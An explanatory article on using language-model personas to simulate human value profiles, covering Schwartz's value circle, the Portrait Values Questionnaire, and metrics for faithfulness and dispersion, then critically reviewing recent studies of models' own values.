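# Can language-model agents simulate the variety of human values?

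## What is a value profile, and how is one measured?

To simulate human values with a language model, researchers describe a person to the model and have it answer a survey, join a discussion or make a choice as that person would. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions in writing. Researchers want these simulated people because recruiting human respondents is slow and expensive, but the simulations are of little use if they all express the same values.

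Suppose a researcher wants a thousand simulated survey respondents who disagree with each other the way real people do. For each one, she writes a persona prompt, which describes the person the language model should answer as. If the respondents must also talk to each other or act on their answers, she makes each one an agent, which is a language model that works through a series of steps, taking account of what has happened so far, instead of answering once. The hard part is deciding what to put in the prompts. Age, sex and income are easy to list, but two people who share all of these can still disagree about nearly everything, partly because they care about different things.

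To put that into a prompt, she needs a vocabulary for values. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) takes its vocabulary from psychology. One of its prompts begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and goes on to mention prestige and control over others. That prompt covers only one value, but people hold many and rank them differently. Psychologists record this as a value profile, which is a person's scores on a set of basic values, showing how much each matters to that person relative to the others. A written value profile describes the same priorities in ordinary language, without scores. The paper uses the best-known set of basic values, developed by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

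### Schwartz's circle

*Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Values differ from attitudes because they apply across situations. For example, a person's attitude in favour of a lower speed limit outside a school may reflect the value they place on safety, which also bears on their savings accounts and holiday plans. People rarely think about their values when making decisions. According to Schwartz (2022), they notice them mostly when an action would serve one value they cherish at the expense of another.

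Schwartz derived his list from three requirements that every human society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, serves the last two, since people who live together must hold back impulses that would hurt others. The 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) expanded the list to nineteen by dividing several of the ten and adding face and humility on the borders between existing values.

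| Higher-order group | Value | Goal | Narrower values of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Undivided |
| Shared with the next group | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
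| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Border | Face (new in 2012) | Protecting one's public image | |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up customs and religion | Undivided |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint, obedience to rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Border | Humility (new in 2012) | Accepting one's own insignificance | |
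| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The table lists the values in their order around the value circle, so the last row is next to the first. Two values are neighbours if a single action can serve both. Working for a promotion, for example, serves both achievement and power. Defying an authority serves self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity, which lies across the circle. Seeking personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so achievement sits opposite benevolence. A person can care about opposing values but has to pursue them in different acts, at different times or in different settings.

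The four higher-order groups summarise these conflicts as two oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into four, ten or nineteen parts, whichever suits their question.

Measuring societal and personal security separately sometimes shows differences that a single "security" score would hide. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study from Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security tended to expect harm from immigration, while valuing personal security did not predict that expectation.

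The circle also predicts that if a trait correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the other values should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle, reaching their lowest point at the opposite value. Religiosity fits this pattern, correlating most positively with tradition and least positively, or most negatively, with hedonism. Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. Evidence for the nineteen values came at first from 6,059 people in ten countries, and their order largely matched the prediction, with a few values out of place. These are tendencies across many people, and plenty of individuals don't follow them.

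### The questionnaire

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values without asking people outright how much they value "equality" or "wealth", which would assume that they have thought about their values in the abstract. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rate how much that person resembles them. For example, a hedonism item reads "It is important to her to have a good time", and men read the same item about a man. The possible answers are "not like me at all" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "somewhat like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6). Four of the six express some resemblance because in trials people mostly used that side of the scale. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the items for that value.

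*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the three main versions of the questionnaire. The 40-item version and the short 21-item version measure the ten values. The revised version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values.

The 21-item version matters most for simulation because the European Social Survey (ESS) included it in each of its first eleven rounds. The ESS interviews random samples of the population in some thirty countries, so researchers can compare a simulation with the profiles of many thousands of real people. The ESS codes "very much like me" as 1, not 6, so users of the data have to check which way the scale runs.

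That series breaks at Round 12 (2025–26), when the ESS switched to a new scale of 20 shorter, gender-neutral items, such as "It is important to this person to be wealthy". Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that old and new scores are not directly comparable, although they expect the relative importance of values to stay much the same. In their interviews before the launch, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they are today. Rewording single items would not solve this problem, and the introduction to the new scale includes the word "now".

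Psychologists also have a serious, more technical complaint about the PVQ. Answers to items that should measure the same value often correlate only weakly, while neighbouring values overlap so much that they are hard to separate statistically. Researchers usually measure agreement between items with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect, and commonly hope for 0.7 or more. For the 21-item version, Schwartz himself reports an average of 0.57 across the ten values, with a low of 0.41.

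Schwartz and colleagues reply that the problem came from defining the values too broadly. Universalism includes both justice for strangers and care for nature, so a fair measure needs items on each, but a person may feel strongly about one and care little about the other. Narrower values should therefore bring better agreement between items, and they do in the 57-item version, where agreement averages 0.77 when scored for ten values and 0.72 for nineteen. Neighbouring values still overlap somewhat, since only 65% of the 90 samples that took this version showed all nineteen values as distinct.

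So the defence works for the new instrument and does little for the old data. Anyone who uses ESS profiles up to Round 11 as the human standard has two items for most values, three for universalism, and a fair amount of noise in each individual's scores. The noise partly cancels out in a national average. It does not cancel when a researcher compares one simulated respondent with one real person. (Whether the PVQ measures values at all when a language model fills it in is a further problem.)

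### Centring

Some people give high answers to every item, so before comparing profiles, researchers usually subtract each person's average over all items from each of that person's value scores to get centred scores. The example below uses invented numbers and, to keep it short, only four values with one item each.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
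| Ruth, raw | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Paul, raw | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ines, raw | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Ruth, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Paul, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ines, centred | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Ruth's raw scores are all two points higher than Paul's, yet their priorities are identical. Paul and Ines both give benevolence a raw score of 4, but centring shows that it is Ines's lowest priority and ties with independence as Paul's highest.

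Schwartz does this because behaviour follows from trade-offs. Whether Ines gives up her weekend to help a friend depends on how much she values helping compared with whatever else she could do with it.

Centring makes each person's scores add up to zero (exactly, when every value has the same number of items), so nobody can score high on everything, and some values must correlate negatively even if the underlying answers are random. With ten values that vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/9 (about −0.11). If opposing values conflict in a simulated population, centring may therefore account for a little of that conflict.

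Centring also discards information. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) found in five samples that people's average rating correlated almost perfectly (0.978 to 0.995) with the main dimension along which their answers varied. That dimension accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, which is a lot to dismiss as a habit of giving high ratings. Borg and Bardi argue that a high average can mean that values in general guide a person more than they guide other people.

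The choice also changes results. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi discuss, the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality is −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones. Schwartz's side of the argument does not require centring everywhere. The scoring manual for the revised questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use it and which should not. Centring is the natural choice for a profile, which shows how much each value matters to a person relative to the others. To judge how widely a population's answers spread, it would be sensible to look at the raw scores as well.

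### What human profiles look like

Average rankings of values are surprisingly similar around the world. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54. It used an older questionnaire that lists abstract values. Benevolence ranked first in all three sets, followed closely by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. A typical country's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the others. The clearest exception was Africa, where every sample of black teachers or students put conformity first. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put it first.

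This makes some impressive-looking results easy to get. Chile's sample fitted the common pattern worst of the 13 national samples, yet still correlated with it at 0.80. A model with no information about Chileans would therefore score 0.80 by giving them everyone else's average. Schwartz and Bardi advise psychologists to read any group's profile against the shared baseline, and the same advice applies to simulations.

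Individuals within each country differ widely, even though the country averages are similar. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) sorted about 92,000 ESS responses from 30 countries into types. For each of the ten values, they used the circle to predict how someone who puts that value first would rank the rest. Someone whose top value is stimulation should put hedonism and self-direction next, then achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, and the three conservation values last. They correlated each respondent's centred profile with all ten predicted rankings and assigned the respondent to the best match if the correlation was at least 0.50.

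No type accounted for as much as a third of the respondents in any country. In Sweden in Round 7 (2014), 31% matched the universalism type, 21% benevolence and 18% self-direction. In Poland in the same round, 27% matched benevolence, 20% conformity, 12% tradition and under 3% self-direction. Witte and colleagues therefore object to describing a culture by its average member, who may resemble few of its people. The same objection applies to a simulated population of a thousand near-copies of the average Pole.

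About 30% of people overall matched none of the ten, and the country figures that Witte and colleagues list run from 18.7% in Sweden to 54.0% in Israel. In work on language models, Yehudai and colleagues miscite this result as showing that up to 53% of individuals have no single dominant value, and they built several simulated populations around that number. The 53.0% figure is for Hungary in one round, and it counts people who matched none of the ten, who may still have a dominant value. For example, a man who ranks universalism first, power second and benevolence last has a clear dominant value, but he may go unclassified because the rest of his ranking does not follow the circle. Witte and colleagues suggest that unclassified people may give similar weight to values that ought to conflict. Measurement noise probably contributes too, since most values are measured with only two items.

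The circle poorly describes the value profiles of roughly three in ten Europeans. A researcher who generates simulated respondents strictly from the theory will therefore produce a population that fits the circle more closely than the real one does.

### The cultural map

The main alternative to Schwartz's theory is the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It uses data from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned people in countries on every continent since the early 1980s, to place people and countries on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People near the traditional end attach great importance to God, take pride in their nation and reject abortion. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People near the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those near the self-expression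 end trust other people, tolerate homosexuality and sign petitions.

Part of the second axis comes from Inglehart's earlier work on what he called materialist and post-materialist values. According to Schwartz, Inglehart found that older people in much of the world care more about security, while younger people care more about self-expression and quality of life. Inglehart thought people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards, so he attributed this difference to the conditions in which each generation grew up.

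Schwartz reasoned from human needs to a list of values and then tested the list. Inglehart and Welzel instead started from survey answers across many societies, and their axes are the dimensions that best summarised those answers. Dülmer, a sociologist at the University of Cologne, observes that several large studies, including theirs, inferred cultural values from survey findings in this way.

That makes the map better at distinguishing countries, such as Sweden and Nigeria, than people within the same country. It has no axis for self-interest against concern for others, which is one of the two axes in Schwartz's scheme, so someone who puts their career first and someone who puts helping others first can share a point on the map if both are secular, trusting and tolerant. Many of its questions also concern particular issues, and a model could answer them correctly from a country's usual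 opinions without representing anyone's priorities.

Schwartz's profiles have the opposite gap. A profile can show that tradition matters to a woman, but not whether she believes in God or what she thinks about abortion, and two people with the same profile may vote for different parties. The standard questionnaires also leave out context on purpose, although Schwartz grants that a person's priorities at work or in the family may differ from her general ones. Some waves of the WVS included a short Schwartz scale, with one item per value (even fewer than the ESS), so researchers can get both value priorities and specific beliefs for the same respondents.

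## What would make a simulation faithful, and what would make it diverse?

Researchers need separate measures of faithfulness, or how well a simulated respondent or population matches the people it stands for, and dispersion, or how widely the answers spread. A simulated population can match a country's average even if all its members give nearly the same answer. It can also vary as widely as the country does while giving the wrong answers for almost every person in it.

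### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) set an early and influential standard in political science with *Out of One, Many*. They took details of real participants in American surveys, such as race, age, ideology and party, and turned them into short first-person backstories. They then had GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, continue the text with an answer. They called the result a silicon sample.

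GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. The backstories solve this problem if they come from a representative survey. The simulated share of people voting for a candidate is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(vote | B) × P(B). The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people, so the model only has to supply P(vote | B), the way each kind of person votes.

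That only works if the model knows how each kind of person answers. Argyle and colleagues named this property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria:

- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People who read an answer can infer the background and attitudes in the prompt.
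- The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

GPT-3 did well on all four. Judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human word lists about the two American parties and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Trump's share of the 2016 presidential vote was 43.2% in the silicon sample and 47.7% among the real respondents. Argyle and colleagues concluded that, within US politics, researchers could confidently use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents.

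The voting result is less impressive because the backstories included party and ideology. GPT-3's answers matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in each of three elections, but only 53% of independents in 2020, barely better than chance.

Argyle and colleagues cautioned that fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. None of their four criteria concerns dispersion, and none has a numerical threshold. Without thresholds, a researcher can try several models, settings and amounts of demographic detail and keep whichever combination matches best. Cummins (2025) examines this risk in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*.

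### Five tests

Later work relies more on measurements. The simplest compares the order of average values. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave models the 57-item PVQ hundreds of times, centred the scores and ranked the nineteen values by their averages. They compared this ranking with that of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, using Spearman's rank correlation:

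ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. High scores are easy to get because most countries share the same ranking.

Reproducing how values correlate across respondents is harder. One test is whether the simulated people who care most about tradition also care about conformity, and less about stimulation. Nineteen values make 171 pairs, too many to compare by eye, so researchers use multidimensional scaling to draw the correlations as a map. Each value is a point, and values with strong positive correlations lie close together while negatively correlated ones lie far apart, as nearly as two dimensions allow. In maps made from human answers, the values roughly form the value circle.

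A map made this way has no fixed north and no fixed scale, so two maps can look different and still have the same shape. Procrustes alignment removes these accidents. Researchers centre both maps on the same point, give them the same overall size, and then rotate, flip and rescale the simulated map until its points lie as close as possible to the human ones. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, write what is left over as

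M² = min ‖X − sYR‖²

where X and Y hold the coordinates of the human and simulated points, R is a rotation or reflection and s a change of scale. Identical shapes give 0, and 1 means no correspondence at all.

Schwartz's four higher-order groups can be placed at the corners of a square, in their order around the circle. If a simulation produces the same square but rotated, M² is 0. If it swaps self-enhancement and conservation, so that openness to change lies opposite self-enhancement, no rotation can restore the original order and M² is 0.75. Yehudai and colleagues report 1 − M² as a similarity score and call their scores of around 0.8 "correlations", although a score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the squared distance remains after the best alignment.

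Neither the ranking nor the map measures how widely the respondents vary. If every simulated respondent moved nine tenths of the way towards the average, the variance would fall to a hundredth of its original value, but the ranking, the correlations and the map would stay the same.

To test the match with individuals, researchers build a digital twin, a simulated respondent based on one real person's data, and compare its answers with that person's. Perfect agreement is out of reach because people do not always agree with themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, therefore put the same questions to their participants again two weeks later. How well people's earlier answers predict their later ones sets a practical limit, the retest ceiling. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match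 60%, the twins reach 60/80, or 75%, of the ceiling. For correlations, Park and colleagues use Spearman's correction:

corrected r = r / √(people's retest correlation × the simulation's correlation with its own repeat run)

An accuracy figure also needs a simple baseline for comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a lookup table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time. None of the four models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) did better.

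For dispersion, the usual measure is the variance ratio:

variance ratio = variance of the simulated answers / variance of the human answers

A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers are too alike, and a ratio above 1 means they are too spread out. Huang and Lee (2026) found both in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement ...*, where three models predicted how strongly 340 Americans agreed that vaccines are safe. The ratio was 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

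Gemini gave 63% of the respondents the same answer and put 1% of them in the neutral category, which 26% of the real people had chosen. Its high 0.91 and almost exactly correct average don't reveal this mismatch, so Huang and Lee also report the Wasserstein distance, which is how many steps along the scale the answers must move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. For Gemini it was 0.38 of a step on a five-point scale.

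The last test concerns groups. Statisticians split the variance of a set of answers into a part between groups, which comes from differences in the groups' averages, and a part within them. The share between groups is

η² = variance between groups / total variance

Group traits such as political views usually explain a small share of the variation in people's answers, because people differ much more within groups than between them. Chen and colleagues subtract this human share from the model's and call the difference a stereotyping index. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations.

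### Six people and three simulations

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Six people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6. Those who answer 1, 3 and 5 belong to group X, and those who answer 2, 4 and 6 belong to group Y. Three simulations produce answers for these six people, listed in the same order.

| | Group X | Group Y | Mean | Variance ratio | Correlation with the people | Variance between groups |
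|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Simulation A | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 100% |
| Simulation B | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 3.5 | 1 | −0.83 | 9% |
| Simulation C | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 100% |

The variance of the real answers, their average squared distance from the mean of 3.5, is 2.92. In simulation A, every answer is half a point from the mean, so the variance is 0.25, about 9% of the human variance. The real group averages, 3 and 4, are also half a point from the mean, so the human variance between groups is also 0.25.

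Simulation A gives each person their group's average answer. When only a person's group is known, that guess has the smallest expected squared error, but it leaves almost no dispersion. A good predictor with little information will therefore produce too little variation. Even Huang and Lee's benchmark, a conventional statistical model given the same six facts about each person as the language models, had a variance ratio of only 0.71 on vaccine safety. To restore the spread, a simulation has to vary its answers within each group without information about who should get which answer, so its errors about individuals will grow.

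In practice, one measure can also improve while another gets worse. When Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts as formal survey records, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about confidence in federal oversight of vaccines agreed better with individuals' answers, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. But the overall distribution of its answers moved further from the human one.

Simulation B has the right mean, the right variance and the right difference between the groups, but it gets most of the individuals backwards. A and B each match two of the six people exactly, so they score the same on exact matches, but B's average error is 2.7 points, compared with 1.3 for A.

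In simulations A and C, group membership explains all the variation, so η² is 100% for both. Both make the members of each group alike, but A keeps the real one-point gap between the groups' averages, while C widens it to three points. Stereotyping in the full sense involves both making members alike and widening the gap, so studies should report the gap alongside η². Chen and colleagues do this, and found that their models inflated such gaps two- to fourfold.

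Real simulations can be good on one measure and poor on the rest. Lam and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics as 2,012 Singaporeans from the WVS. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a moderate error. But the answers kept only about 24% of the human standard deviation, which for a single question would mean only 6% of the variance. On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. Lam and colleagues drew the maps with a related method for categorical answers. The maps had an M² between 0.47 and 0.76, compared with less than 0.001 when they resampled the real respondents.

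A simulation could match the human answers to every question and still contain no believable people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built a population with the right distribution for every question by drawing each answer separately from the human answers to that question. As a result, the same respondent may be devout in one answer and an atheist in the next. On one summary measure of correlations, this population scored about as high as one half of the human sample did when compared with the other half. They therefore treat each respondent's complete set of answers as a point and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one.

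### Which use needs which test

To estimate a national average, a simulation only has to get the average right, so any of the three simulations above would do. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two small models with ESS respondents from 30 countries. With Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the country's name to a short demographic description raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the match with individuals stayed negligible. Wang concludes that such simulations can support exploratory rankings of countries if each question is checked first, but not inferences about individuals or distributions. The mean of neighbouring countries' real results was closer to each country's level than any of the simulations were.

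A ranking is often enough for survey designers choosing between draft questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents' average answers put 22 questions in roughly the same order as people's answers did, with a correlation of 0.71, but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do.

For predicting one person, the relevant measure is the individual match, compared with both the floor and the retest ceiling. Dispersion matters little here, and simulation A would be the best of the three.

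The variance ratio, the full distribution, the share of variance between groups and the correlations between values all matter for studying disagreement. Simulation B would serve well for this purpose, even though it is wrong about most individuals. It would fail if a researcher joined its answers to real records, for example to test whether people who value tradition go to church more often, because the people it presents as most traditional are among the least traditional.

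Simulation C would make the country look neatly divided into X and Y. Errors like this can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues tested whether their models could identify which demographic group holds an attitude most strongly, something a company or ministry might want to know. The models picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

A simulated society, in which agents talk to and influence each other, needs nearly all of these properties. Its agents don't need to match particular individuals if they are invented, but they respond to each other's statements, so an error in the starting population can spread. The agents have little to argue about if they all start out alike, and they may never change their views if they start in two camps.

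A model can follow its assigned personas closely and still exaggerate the differences between people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with low, neutral or high levels of personality traits. The models that kept most closely to the assigned levels put the high and low personas 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations apart. The paper compares this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups. That comparison is harsh, because those groups weren't sorted by the trait being measured. But if people were sorted into thirds on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4, still far less than the models' personas did.

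Researchers also have to compare the spread of answers again after the agents talk, because a group that starts with a realistic spread may agree too easily. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) pairs human groups with simulated ones that have the same participants and task. It measures the disagreement left after discussion by the variance of the members' final answers, which is zero when the group is unanimous.

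## What does a values questionnaire measure when a language model answers it?

A researcher gives the PVQ to a simulated respondent to check whether the model has taken on the values she assigned to it. The results could mislead her if the model's own values affect its answers despite the persona, or if those answers poorly predict its responses elsewhere.

### Does a model without a persona have values?

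In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models. They asked each model 242 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey in each of 625 situations, or about 150,000 questions per model. The situations varied economic pressure, social norms, risks to the community and social rank. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

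The paper sorts its human respondents into five types: the Curious Idealist (37.1%), the Quiet Conformist (24.4%), the Conventional Authority (14.4%), the Driven Achiever (13.7%) and the Dynamic Challenger (10.5%). Dynamic Challengers stand out for high scores on stimulation, power and self-direction. This type, the rarest among the respondents, was the nearest match for nine of the twelve large commercial models in the paper's main comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for only one of the ten smaller open models.

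Many models were also far from the average person. The average distance between people was 0.53, while GPT-5 was 0.97 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 from it. Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer, at 0.61. About half of the models varied less across all their situations than people within any one country differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and conclude that language models cannot stand in for diverse human populations.

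There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion, because the ten scores do not measure quite the same thing as the PVQ. The WVS questions were not written to measure Schwartz's values, so the study used five language models to label each question with the values it reflects. All five labelled the question about the importance of friends as reflecting stimulation and conformity, although benevolence would be the more obvious choice. The resulting human average ranks universalism first and power second, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found that power ranks last.

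The scores are also uncentred, so the Quiet Conformist's low scores on every value may reflect a habit of giving low answers more than any set of priorities. A model's nearest type need not be a close match. Power helps define the Dynamic Challenger, but none of the twelve commercial models had power among its top three values.

The narrow spread is weak evidence too. A country's spread comes from thousands of people, while each model's comes from a single model answering in different situations. One person answering in 625 situations would probably also vary less than a country. To test whether a model can represent a population, researchers have to give it the backgrounds or values of different people.

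Zhang and colleagues also describe a paradox. Models "swing", giving different answers when someone repeats or slightly rewords a question, yet they show "rigidity", returning to the same stance even when a prompt tells them to change it. The main demonstration has little to do with values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji went with a tweet, five times per tweet, with little randomness. Their answers varied on more than half of the tweets, but they gave their most common answer more often than the correct one, by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3. This shows that the models repeat errors, but the test doesn't show whether they resist correction, because nobody tried to correct them.

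In a later, more relevant experiment from the paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to shift each value in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by about as much as countries typically differ. By their count, a prompt was enough in 12 of the 20 cases, and in 17 when they repeated the test with other data. Prompting did not shift tradition enough in either model in either test. That could make it hard to simulate traditional people with these models, but it does not show that values are generally hard to shift with prompts.

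So models without a persona have recurring tendencies, and prompts can change most of them. The tendencies a researcher finds depend heavily on the instrument she uses. Stimulation ranked first for nine of the twelve commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested. With a different instrument, most of the 44 models tested favoured benevolence, security and self-direction.

### Value Portrait

That instrument comes from Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*. They wanted test items that resemble what people actually say to chatbots, and they built them in five steps:

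1. They collected 104 real queries from conversations with chatbots, Reddit posts about personal conflicts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby.
2. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each query, 520 in all.
3. They recruited 681 people, who took the 21-item PVQ and rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each reply.
4. They correlated the ratings of each reply with the raters' scores on each value. If people who care more about security feel closer to a reply, it becomes a security item. They kept correlations above 0.3 that were statistically significant.
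5. A model rates the replies as the people did, and its centred average over the security items is its security score.

The advantage is that nobody has to judge which value a text expresses, a task that people and models do badly. Han and colleagues took samples from two older datasets, whose makers had labelled each text with a value, and asked people how closely the texts matched their own thinking. The labels fitted the values of the people who agreed with the texts for only 5% of items in one dataset and 10% in the other. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a particular value, it succeeded only 11.25% of the time.

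Models also rate the items for each value consistently. Cronbach's alpha runs from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, far higher than for people's answers to the 21-item PVQ. These alphas are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because alpha rises with the number of items and can also rise if some models simply give higher ratings than others.

The links between replies and values are less certain. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction occurs by chance about 4% of the time. There are 5,200 combinations of a reply and a value, so about 220 would exceed that threshold even if no reply were related to any value. Han and colleagues found 549 that did. Most of these links are probably real, but many may not be, and the noise in the short PVQ affects all of them.

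When they prompted GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by just 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o does not understand benevolence well, but the problem could equally be the benevolence items, which come from few of the queries.

GPT-4o wrote every reply in Value Portrait, so the items cover only the range of opinion that GPT-4o produces when asked for variety. A model taking the test is also still describing itself, as it does on the PVQ, because it rates how similar each reply is to its own thoughts.

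### Questionnaire answers against likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, removed the self-description. They kept the replies from Value Portrait but calculated how likely each model was to write them. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's successive pieces gives the probability of the whole reply. Since the result is tiny, they worked with its logarithm:

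score for a value = average over queries of [average log P(reply | query) over the replies linked to that value]

In a test of eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) ranked the models' values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Rankings based on reply probabilities correlated at only 0.31 with the 40-item version and 0.28 with the 21-item version. The correlation with the 40-item version varied a lot between models. It was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

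Part of this gap may come from the new measure. Long replies have lower probabilities than short ones, so a value can score badly because its replies are long. Song and colleagues checked this by averaging each reply's probability over its length, and the correlations fell further, to −0.04 and −0.16. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the drop also shows how much the probability profile depends on a technical choice. The replies for different values also answer different queries, some of which may suit a model's usual style better than others, so comparing replies to the same query would be fairer.

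Song and colleagues tested whether the PVQ predicts people's reactions to these replies. They estimated the links between replies and values from four fifths of the raters and checked them on the rest. People felt closer to replies that matched their PVQ profile, but the relationship was very weak (a partial correlation of 0.06 for single ratings). Since a questionnaire profile is a poor predictor of even a person's reaction to any one reply, we shouldn't expect a model's two profiles to match closely.

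### Items that reveal what they measure

The models' PVQ answers depended more on the value being measured than their replies did. In the 40-item version, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 23% for random labels. Value labels explained about 4% of the variation in reply probabilities, no more than random labels would.

Researchers often take such consistency as a sign that a model has stable values. Song and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the models can identify what each item is about. The PVQ item about having a good time is plainly about hedonism, and a model that identifies this can answer all the hedonism items alike. Song and colleagues gave seven of the models an item and the definition of a value and asked whether the two matched. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, the models scored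 0.69 on the 40-item PVQ and 0.09 on Value Portrait. However, some of Value Portrait's links between items and values may be chance findings that no reader could recognise, and there is no human score for comparison.

Rewriting the items is a better test. Song and colleagues replaced obvious wording with descriptions of concrete behaviour. For example, "is talkative", from a personality questionnaire, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ, it fell from 53% to 43%, and only five of the eight models showed a drop. The effect may have been small because the rewritten PVQ items were still fairly easy to recognise. The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven for values.

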